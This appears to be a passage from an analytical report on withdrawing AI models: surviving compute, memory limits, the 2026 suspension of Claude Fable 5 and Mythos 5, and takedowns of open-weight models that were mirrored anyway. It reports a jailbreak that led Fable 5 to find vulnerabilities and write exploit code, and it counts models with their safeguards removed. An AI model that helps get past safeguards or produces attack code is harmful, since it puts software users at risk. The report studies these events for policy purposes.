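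Reaching 99% would be extremely difficult. Orders to the five largest American owners alone would leave 29%, or 5.8 million H100-equivalents, the equivalent of 725,000 servers. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, the 1% left over would also more than triple every year.

The remaining 200,000 also exceed the 100,000 GPUs that Barnett gives as the upper figure for training a frontier model, but scattered servers would be far less useful for training successors than for running finished copies.

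### How much memory one instance needs

A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), about the size that Barnett gives for the top open models. An H200, a later version of the H100, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. After loading the weights, the server has 128 gigabytes left, or 16 per chip.

The model would run, but users' conversations have to fit into that space, so it could serve only a few people at once if they gave it long documents.

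Compressing the weights to half a byte each shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes. The same server then has 628 gigabytes of working memory, almost five times as much as before. The operator could instead divide the chips into two groups of four, each with 564 gigabytes, and run one instance on each group with 64 gigabytes to spare.

The effect is greater on older hardware. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them cannot hold the uncompressed file. The table also includes the newer chips in the racks that Epoch AI modelled, which have about 186 gigabytes each.

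| Eight chips with | Total memory | Left over at one byte per weight | Left over at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB each | 640 GB | Does not fit | 140 GB |
| 141 GB each | 1,128 GB | 128 GB | 628 GB |
| 186 GB each | 1,488 GB | 488 GB | 988 GB |

In the 1% example, each of the 25,000 H100 servers could run one compressed instance. Without compression, each instance would need two servers, so at most 12,500 could run. Compression can make a model's answers somewhat worse, but for most users the compressed version would be a close substitute for the original.

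### How far behind home computers are

A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 48 billion weights at half a byte each, less than a twentieth of the trillion-weight model. It would actually hold fewer, because it also needs working memory. People with ordinary computers therefore have to use much smaller models.

The best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That gap is shorter than the six months to a year given earlier, although it had widened slightly since October 2025.

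The gap is at least four months for home computers, because they can run only some of the open-weight models. It is probably larger, since the top open models need about a terabyte of memory. After a withdrawal, someone with a gaming card would therefore be left with an older level of performance than someone with a large server.

But that level keeps rising. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to a Stanford report that Gomes cites. Some of that fall came from smaller models that do the same work, so cheaper machines have gradually become able to run tasks that once needed a data centre.

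### Downloads and altered versions

Gomes notes that Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. These include original models and modified versions, some of which have had their safeguards removed.

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method of removing safeguards, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Models altered by other methods add to that total. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that the developer of one tool for removing safeguards gave the Financial Times his own figures: people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Some of those models are presumably among the 6,000 on Hugging Face, so adding the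 two numbers would count them twice.

Thirteen million downloads would average about 3,700 per model, but the number of people using the models, or of running instances, could be higher or lower. A company that installs the same model on ten servers may download it ten times, and many people try a model once and then leave the file on a disk. The count can also be too low, because somebody can download a file once and copy it to a hundred machines.

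This is hard to correct for because developers cannot see what happens to the files. There would be 130,000 instances if one download in 100 were running at a given moment, and 1,300 if one in 10,000 were.

Download counts are more useful for estimating how many places a model could restart from. Extra files add little activity once all the available chips are in use, but each one still counts under the strict measure of success.

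### Self-hosted servers

Internet scans come closer to counting running models. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default, only the computer it is installed on can use it, but the owner can open it to the internet, where researchers can find it by scanning.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 internet-exposed Ollama AI servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Nearly a third were in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*.

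The total includes many machines that were online only briefly. The scanners detected 36% of the hosts just once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for about 76% of all observations. A group of 5,000 capable hosts was online 87% of the time and ran an average of 1.8 models each, so this group alone had about 7,800 models running at any moment. The number of self-hosted models worldwide must be higher, because the scan could not detect computers that keep Ollama private or use other software.

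Most of the hosts run small models. Models with 8 to 14 billion weights were the most common, on 26% of hosts, and 72% of the formats stored each weight in four bits, or half a byte. The scan therefore counted compressed derivatives more often than exact copies. A model with 14 billion weights takes about 7 gigabytes in this form, around a seventieth of the compressed trillion-weight model. A machine bought for the small model usually couldn't run the large one, so most of the 175,108 hosts could not readily run a frontier model.

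Centralised action could shut down many of the hosts in this network but not all of them, and in that sense SentinelLABS are right to describe the network as impossible to turn off centrally. About 32% of the hosts, or 56,000, were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which can disable a customer's machine. Another 32% were on telecom and residential networks, where perhaps no one has a contractual right to do so. The researchers could not determine the network type for 16%.

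The hosts also depend heavily on a few developers. SentinelLABS ranked models by hosts, observations and days online, and each time Meta's Llama came first, Alibaba's Qwen2 second and Google's Gemma2 third. If those companies stopped publishing weights, the hosts' owners would have to get the next generation of models from another developer.

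## What happened when closed models were withdrawn

The best evidence of what users do on the day a model disappears comes from closed models. The developer controls the weights, so it can stop every known instance at once, and researchers can then see where the users go. Chip counts and internet scans show where a withdrawn model could run again, but they don't show what its users do.

The clearest case is the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. A government order set the date, so the timing did not depend on the models' popularity or on whether users were already leaving.

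### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was offered to the public with strong protections against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

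Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

That evening, a software developer ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It got its last reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59, Willison (2026) reported. Anthropic had therefore cut off his access just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. In the error message, Anthropic told him to use Opus 4.8, an older model.

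### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic went much further, requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world and to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

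The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm's lawyers know of no earlier case in which these grounds were used to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

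It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. American rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. Commerce had itself said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

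According to the essay, Commerce would probably reply that foreign developers can distil a model from its answers, so giving them access is equivalent to releasing the model. The essay's response is that this argument is weak, because the same rules exempt compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. A single department could take a frontier model offline within an evening, on uncertain legal authority, because the developer complied before disputing the order.

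### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking people at login would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that other companies had built the models into internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents. A request might reach Anthropic from a server in Ohio on behalf of an employee in Toronto. Anthropic would have needed to know who was behind each request to obey the order selectively, so it disabled both models for everyone.

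Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access without notice and had no contractual claim against Anthropic. American users also lost access, although the order did not target them. A government that wants to cut off one group quickly may have to cut off others too, unless developers have already verified their customers.

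Access returned in stages. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list of partners had over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because vetting 100 organisations is easier than vetting millions of individuals. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

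The service was slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Most subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, then had to pay for it with usage credits.

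### What programmers did without Fable 5

The most detailed evidence on users comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose changes to it through pull requests. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, helps write a pull request, it can add a line naming the model used. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used these lines to follow 297 developers who had tried Fable 5 in its first three days.

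Of their pull requests with a Claude line, 82.3% listed Fable 5 in those three days, and 0.9% did during the suspension. The few during the suspension probably came from work begun earlier or from wrong labels. The model's own activity in this group therefore fell by about 99%.

Opus 4.8 accounted for 74.6% of the labelled pull requests during the suspension. Some developers had already been using it, but its share in the first three days was at most 17.7%, because the other pull requests named Fable 5. Its share therefore rose by at least 57 percentage points, or 70% of the share that Fable 5 lost.

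The developers did not slow down while Fable 5 was suspended. Counting all pull requests, labelled or not, each developer opened an average of 4.8 a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it returned. The share accepted within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, and the 95% confidence interval, from −1.4 to +4.3, includes zero. Anthropic had reported that Fable 5 scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding test.

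By the earlier formula, displacement looks close to 100%. But most of the developers' work carried no Claude line. The share that did was 16.5% in the first three days and 6.7% during the suspension, the same as before the release. For the rest, GitHub does not show which AI tool, if any, a developer used. The steady output shows that developers found a way to keep working, but the labels only partly show how. Some may have switched to a rival or written more code by hand.

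These developers could also switch away from Fable 5 unusually easily, because they had used it for three days at most and still had the previous week's tools on their computers. A company that had spent a year building its products around one model would have had more to replace.

### Ordinary work and dangerous work

Hua suggests that the switch made so little difference because developers mostly give AI agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, displacement should be highest for routine tasks and lowest for tasks that only the withdrawn model can do, which matter more to a government worried about misuse.

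The ability that prompted the order seems to have been common among AI models. When Anthropic repeated the tests in the Amazon report, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including older and smaller ones, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, someone who wanted that help in June could have got it from several other models while Fable 5 was offline.

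Kimi K3, an open-weight model released two weeks after the suspension ended, did worse than the leading closed models on harder attacks, according to a British and American government assessment described by Woodward and Rogoyski. In 41 tasks, models had to turn a known flaw in browser software into a working attack. The most capable closed models, tested without their usual safeguards, achieved the most serious result, running code of their choice, on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten.

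An attacker who lost the best closed models and had to fall back on Kimi K3 would therefore have lost some abilities altogether. Withdrawing the closed models could shift nearly all malicious use to other models and still prevent the most dangerous uses, for as long as the substitutes remain less capable.

### Which companies gained

GitHub labels show little about rivals, but OpenRouter's traffic figures cover them because developers can use one account there to send requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, collected OpenRouter's daily counts of the tokens users sent. In the table, Anthropic's traffic in the first and third weeks is the total multiplied by Anthropic's share.

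| Week in June 2026 | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before the release | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| 9–15, release and suspension | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
| 16–22, suspended | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| 23–29, suspended | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5% between the second week and the fourth. In the fourth week it was still more than a fifth higher than before Fable 5. The weekly totals combine Fable 5 with Anthropic's other models, but they are consistent with the GitHub evidence that most users moved to another Claude model.

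The post argues that the share Anthropic lost went mainly to GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The daily figures make this doubtful, because GLM traffic climbed only after Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the suspension began. In the three full days between the two events, GLM traffic averaged about 43 billion tokens a day, below its usual 63 billion, although two of those days were a weekend. After the launch, it rose and settled at around 330 billion.

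GLM's weekly usage was also up nearly 1.9 trillion tokens from early June, about six times as much as Anthropic lost between the second and fourth weeks. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open models had been gaining on OpenRouter since March. Some users may well have tried GLM-5.2 because Fable 5 was gone, but a popular new model would probably have grown in June anyway.

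OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users. OpenAI's services reach around a billion people, but OpenAI had less than 5% of OpenRouter's traffic. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of code, so they probably switch more readily than most users.

### Who came back

After Fable 5 returned, only 26.9% of the 297 developers' labelled pull requests named it. This figure understates how much they went back to it, because another third of the labelled pull requests named no model. Most of those came from one developer who used a custom signature. Excluding the pull requests that named no model, Fable 5's share was about 41%, half its share in the first three days.

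Several other things held it down. The usage cap lasted until 7 July, the American holiday on 4 July fell in the same fortnight, and Anthropic had released another new model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June. The 82.3% starting point was also high because the study included only developers who had tried Fable 5 during those three days. Some users may well have left permanently because of the short suspension, but these numbers are not enough to estimate how many.

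### No copies to fall back on

The suspension worked almost perfectly for Fable 5 itself, largely because nobody outside Anthropic and its cloud partners is known to have had the weights. A rumour of a leak appears to have been unfounded. Neither Anthropic nor the law firms mention an outside copy in their accounts. Without the weights, nobody could restart the model elsewhere or fine-tune a derivative.

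Even if there had been a leak, 19 days would have been too short for much regrowth. In the earlier invented example, if 5,000 of the original 100,000 instances had survived and doubled every 30 days, there would have been about 7,750 by the time Fable 5 came back. The episode is therefore good evidence of how quickly users find a substitute, but it provides almost no evidence about the rate at which copies spread.

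The order did not restrict the training of successors. Sonnet 5 came out on the day the government lifted the controls, and Opus 5 followed on 24 July. However, the government slowed the release of a rival model, GPT-5.6, by asking OpenAI to limit it to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The most obvious closed alternative was therefore also unavailable to most people while Fable 5 was offline, which may have kept more of them on Opus 4.8.

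### GPT-4o and users who did not want a successor

Fable 5's users had reason to hope that the model would return. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, each time intending the withdrawal to be permanent. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and moved everyone to it. Some users complained that the change had broken the way they worked, and OpenAI apologised and brought GPT-4o back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. GPT-4o then stayed until its retirement in 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines the users who campaigned to save it under the name Keep4o.

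When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, a newer model automatically took its place, so GPT-4o's activity there could drop to zero while use of ChatGPT stayed the same. The protests show that a token count would miss a difference that mattered to users. For people who used GPT-4o as a companion, the newer model did not fill the same role, even if it scored better on every test.

*Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of changes to AI companion services, describes a similar reaction at Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters. After the company changed the underlying model, users found the characters repetitive and unlike their old selves, and many preferred the earlier models.

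Attachment of this kind gives people a motive to rebuild a withdrawn model, but they cannot reload GPT-4o because OpenAI never published its weights. They can instruct another model to imitate its manner, or fine-tune an open-weight model on conversations they saved. The result would be a derivative of the other model, with that model's abilities, and would at best be a successor to GPT-4o in tone. That may be enough for people who want a companion, but it would not bring back a dangerous skill that the other model never had.

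### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Users in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. The service kept running elsewhere.

The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky studied Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban by comparing GitHub developers in Italy with developers in other European countries. Hua says the ban did not change the overall output of experienced developers, and sees the Fable 5 results as consistent with that. But Italians lost ChatGPT altogether, while Fable 5's users only had to switch to a slightly weaker model. Programmers in 2023 also relied on AI much less. ChatGPT was then mainly a chat window to copy code from, whereas Claude Code can write a change and submit it. The Italian result is therefore weak evidence of how a total loss would affect programmers now.

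Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks. These tools make a user in Milan appear to be in another country, so the request still reaches the same model in the same data centre. The user's activity on that model therefore continues, whereas it would stop if the user switched to a rival. Such tools could not get around Anthropic's suspension, which applied worldwide, but they could get around an order that covered only one country's users. A ban limited to Italy could also have reduced ChatGPT's total activity by at most Italy's share of it.

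### Outages and the loss of a whole developer

Service outages come closer to a power cut, because they can take away several of a company's models at once and nobody prepares for them. They usually last hours, however, so many people can wait. Diaries can show whether someone waited or did the work by hand, which traffic figures cannot. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) uses diaries to study how office workers and other professionals experience the loss of language models. Because a diary records what one person did, this method is better for studying dependence than for measuring how many requests moved elsewhere.

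The Fable 5 results show what happened when developers lost one model, while a shutdown of the main compute base would remove a company's whole service. At least 70% of the share that Fable 5 lost on GitHub went to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was serving throughout. Powering off the data centres that run Anthropic's models would have stopped Opus 4.8 as well. Those developers and all of Anthropic's other customers would have had to turn to other companies or to open-weight models at a time when spare chips were scarce. Displacement would probably have been slower and less complete than it was in June 2026.

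## What happened when open-weight models were withdrawn

The suspension of Fable 5 showed how users behave but not how copies spread. When a developer withdraws an open-weight model, we can see that copies have already spread to many people, but nobody knows how many of them are running the model.

To estimate what a withdrawal achieved, it would help to know how soon the first mirror (a public re-upload of the same file) appeared, how many people downloaded the model before and after the withdrawal, whether its derivatives stayed available, and whether people kept making new ones.

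### LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March, somebody posted a link to a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face on 6 March, and on 20 March it asked GitHub to remove a script that fetched the model from a mirror. Both sites complied, but the torrent had already been public for three days when Meta made its first request.

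Meta's licence still affected how people shared derivatives. At the end of March, university researchers released Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, but published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so users had to find LLaMA's weights themselves. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, which gave most people a better, legal alternative to the leaked model.

In April 2024, a Microsoft team published WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later. The team said it had missed a required test for toxic output. The licence allowed redistribution, so people who had already downloaded the model could legally upload it again, and did so almost immediately. Commercial services sold access to the larger version long afterwards, and hobbyists kept fine-tuning it.

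The company Runway deleted its repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, in August 2024. A mirror appeared on Hugging Face within days, but many derivatives still pointed to the old address. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, counted 3,038 broken references to that address.

A derivative can survive a broken reference to its parent. A fully fine-tuned model contains all its own weights and runs without its parent. An adapter is a small file of changes that software applies to the parent's weights, so it doesn't work without them. About half of the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4 were adapters, according to Horwitz and colleagues, and the share rose with later versions. A newcomer who tried an adapter for version 1.5 in September 2024 might have got an error message, but anyone who knew about the mirror could change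 the address and still use the adapter.

### VibeVoice

VibeVoice is a Microsoft model that turns text into speech and can imitate a voice from a short recording. Microsoft released it in August 2025 under a licence that allowed copying. In early September, it removed the code for generating speech, saying that people had used the tool in ways it had not intended. The weights of the larger version also disappeared from Microsoft's Hugging Face page, but the weights of a smaller version stayed up.

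After Microsoft withdrew the code and the larger model, volunteers put both back online within days. The model fits on a single gaming graphics card, so the shortage of specialised chips that limits copies of a trillion-weight model was hardly an obstacle. Volunteers also released fine-tuning tools, which made new derivatives easier to produce than when Microsoft distributed the model.

Microsoft continued to develop speech models under the same name. In December 2025 it released a small one with a fixed set of voices, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes. People who only wanted a computer to read articles aloud could switch to it, but anyone who wanted to imitate a particular person had a reason to keep the old copy.

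### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models, many of them adapters. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files there and found that 33,804 (15%) imitated real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that Civitai banned such models in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies.

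*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* cites a journalist's investigation, which reported that about 5,000 of the banned models then moved to Hugging Face. That is about 15% of the 33,804, but the true share that survived is unknown because the two counts may define a model of a real person differently, and copies also went to other sites or stayed on people's own disks.

The most systematic study of such copying, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), covers a wider group of models. On eight hosting sites, it found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that the major sites prohibit or restrict. Most were for sexual images, and only 935 were for depicting real people. The sites had mirrored 41% of the models across platforms, so a copy could exist elsewhere before anyone had a reason to save the model.

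One of the eight sites is an archive with no published content policy. It mostly provides descriptions of models and links to files on other sites. On 24 April 2025, a day after Civitai tightened its rules on other content, many models appeared in the archive. Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration, but a one-day jump could also mean that the archive's operators imported Civitai's listings in bulk.

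Wang and colleagues also report that 12% of the models were still available through the archive after a ban on their original site. They describe the base of this percentage in two ways, as the 8,318 models in the archive, which would give about 1,000 models, and as all 23,947, which would give about 2,900.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found a higher figure by looking at the models that users shared. The study followed a 4chan board for 41 days in early 2026, where people ask for fake sexual images, often of somebody they know. Users shared links to 4,216 models, and nearly all the explicitly sexual ones were on an archive of removed models. The original host had deleted 63% of the models shared at least once through that archive, yet people could still download them. The two studies may describe the same archive, so they may not be independent.

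The 63% is the share of the archive's models that had been deleted elsewhere, not the share of deleted models that survived. Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked, so their sample could not include models that had vanished entirely. If hosts had deleted 10,000 models and the archive had saved 630 of them, along with 370 that nobody had deleted, then 63% of the archive's models would have been deleted elsewhere, but only 6.3% of the deleted models would have survived in the archive. Calculating a survival rate would require a list of every model the hosts removed.

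Newer models may also make the banned ones less important. According to Cui and colleagues, an adapter for imitating one person used to need around 20 photographs, but current video models can work from one. Someone who lost access to an adapter could therefore use a newer general-purpose model that Civitai's ban on models of particular people did not cover.

### A model marketed for cyberattacks

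In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, that its developer had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models by the same developer stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. 何 (2026) reports this in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, citing an article in the newsletter Transformer. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models made for breaking into systems or producing malicious code, but in July the site had more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed.

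A user who missed the deleted model could find a similar one on the same site. The original GLM-5.3 also remained available, so anyone with the right tools could make another variant. Removing safeguards mainly makes a model more willing to help, while much of its skill comes from the original weights. According to 何, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote a working attack on a known browser flaw in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

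Hugging Face took down one derivative and left close substitutes in place, so this case is weak evidence about what removal can achieve. Deleting every version advertised for attacks might have had more effect, although developers could respond by describing their models less openly. Wang and colleagues found that some developers of prohibited image models already disguise the keywords moderators look for.

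### The six withdrawals compared

There seem to be no published figures comparing downloads before and after any of the six withdrawals in the table. When a developer deletes a repository on Hugging Face, its public download counter disappears too, and each mirror starts a new count.

| Withdrawal | First mirror | Downloads before and after | Existing derivatives | New derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
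| LLaMA, March 2023 | Three days before the first takedown request | Unknown | Stayed available | Yes |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Almost immediately | Unknown | Stayed available | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024 | Within days | Unknown | Stayed available, with 3,038 broken references | Number unknown |
| Civitai's models of real people, May 2025 | Exact time unknown | Unknown | About 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face | Number unknown |
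| VibeVoice, September 2025 | Within days | Unknown | Stayed available | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 variant, October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Similar models stayed up | Unknown |

The cases are also unlikely to be typical. Journalists and researchers notice a withdrawal when many people want the model, which also makes it more likely that somebody saved a copy. An obscure model may disappear for good without anyone writing about it.

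### Deleted repositories and the models that depend on them

Studies of whole repositories are less affected by this bias. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 95 of 52,227 repositories, or 0.2%, became inaccessible during the study. Horwitz and colleagues looked only at models that other models descend from and found that 1,612 of 33,870, or 4.8%, had been deleted. The second figure is probably higher partly because it includes deletions from earlier years. Neither study separates safety withdrawals from routine cleanup, and a deleted repository may have a mirror under another name.

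Most derivatives come from a small number of base models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) analysed 109,211 models and found that 161 base models accounted for 98,436 of them (90%), an average of about 611 descendants each.

This makes the originals look like the hubs in the network experiments, but deleting one does not disable its descendants in the same way. Full fine-tunes contain all the weights they need, and existing users of an adapter usually have the parent model on their disks. The loss mainly affects people who want to install an adapter for the first time or make a new derivative, and one good mirror solves the problem for both groups.

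Some surviving copies are more useful than others for making derivatives. Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.4% of compressed models on Hugging Face had no derivatives, probably because developers prefer to fine-tune the more accurate original. If a withdrawal left only compressed copies, people could keep using the model but might make far fewer derivatives. In the well-documented cases, however, the full files survived.

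A model might be recoverable even after every full copy is lost. Horwitz and colleagues point to methods for restoring a deleted model's weights. One method compares several models fine-tuned from the same original, in a way that changed the weights only in a limited, regular pattern, and recovers the original from what they have in common. With today's mirrors nobody needs to do this, but an authority trying to eliminate a model might have to remove its derivatives as well.

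Downloads of a model's descendants also continue after the original is withdrawn. For about half of the models with descendants, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself. In an invented example, an original has 10,000 downloads a month and its descendants have 15,000. If the developer deleted the original and 4,000 of its downloads moved to a mirror, downloads of the original would fall by 60%, but the family's total would fall by only 24%, from 25,000 to 19,000. No one has measured what share of downloads moves to a mirror.

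### Whether removal achieves anything

Complete copies of LLaMA, WizardLM-2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and VibeVoice all remained public after the models were withdrawn. By the strict standard that no copy may still run, these withdrawals failed. Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should focus on preventing the publication of harmful models instead of deleting them afterwards.

The withdrawals may still have reduced total activity. Someone who follows the right forum can easily find a mirror, but a casual user who clicks on a dead link may choose another model. The broken references to Stable Diffusion 1.5 show that its removal created such obstacles, but they don't show how many people gave up.

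Some developers' behaviour also suggests that moderation makes copying harder. Wang and colleagues found that some put sensitive words in the descriptions of their own models to discourage others from re-uploading them, because a stricter site might reject the copy. These developers probably expect moderation to work at least some of the time.

Many users also depend on a company to run the model for them. Wang and colleagues found two companies that offered 3,930 of the prohibited image models as an online service. Their customers never receive the weights, so closing the service would cut them off as abruptly as the suspension of Fable 5 cut off its users. Taking down a download page doesn't cut them off, because the companies already have the file. This is why WizardLM-2 remained on sale through commercial services.

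A withdrawal can also end official updates and support, which matters to businesses that need bugs fixed or help when the software fails. The model itself is less affected because its weights do not wear out. A copy of VibeVoice will imitate a voice as well in five years as it does now, as long as somebody maintains the software around it, which volunteers already do.

Losing support drives users away from a model gradually, as its successors improve. The effect is probably weakest among people who want an ability that the successor lacks. A withdrawal could remove most of a model's ordinary users over a year or two but hardly affect people who want it for fraud, which is the opposite of what a government would want.

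Removing a model is probably most effective early, while few people have the file. That period can be less than a day for a model from a well-known company, as it was for WizardLM-2. A developer may have more time if nobody has advertised the model.

### The claim that restriction moves use out of sight

Gomes argues that restrictions can make matters worse. When people lose legal access, he expects demand to move to foreign providers, smuggled hardware and unofficial tools, where oversight is minimal. He expects less of this if people have a supervised alternative. The argument is plausible, but most of his evidence is about something else.

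He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or less than half a percent of the estimated 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. There may be many more such networks, and the case shows that some buyers evade chip controls, but it isn't evidence of what users do when a model is withdrawn.

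The research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders. In 69% of their organisations, the leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools that the employer prohibited. This figure combines suspicion with proof, and there is no figure from before the bans, so it can't show that the bans led anyone to use AI in secret. Such use is also hidden only from the employer. If an employee secretly opens ChatGPT on a phone, OpenAI can still see the request and close the account.

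Gomes also mentions the growth of Hugging Face and the popularity of programs for running models at home, but both happened while most open-weight models were freely available. Lower costs and better small models could explain them as well as restriction could, and he does not compare places with and without restrictions.

The withdrawals give Gomes's claim mixed support. Many of Civitai's banned models went to Hugging Face and a public archive, both of which had weaker rules or enforcement, but outsiders could still find and count them there. Cui and colleagues did find invitations to private groups on Discord and Telegram, which is closer to what Gomes describes. They do not report how many people joined or whether takedowns had driven them there.

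When Fable 5 went offline, most of the programmers in the GitHub study seem to have moved to another Anthropic model. That fits his prediction that if people have a supervised alternative, their use will remain observable. A fair test of the rest of his argument would require a popular model to become unavailable with no good legal substitute, and a way to measure private use before and after.

### Why private use cannot be seen

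Such a measurement is difficult because running a model at home does not involve the developer. The host's server can record the time of a download and the internet address that requested it. After that, the user can disconnect the computer and load the weights from the disk without sending any request over the internet. Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026) quotes a legal blog as saying that people who run models locally share no data with AI companies. This privacy protects material such as a doctor's notes or a company's code, but it also hides misuse.

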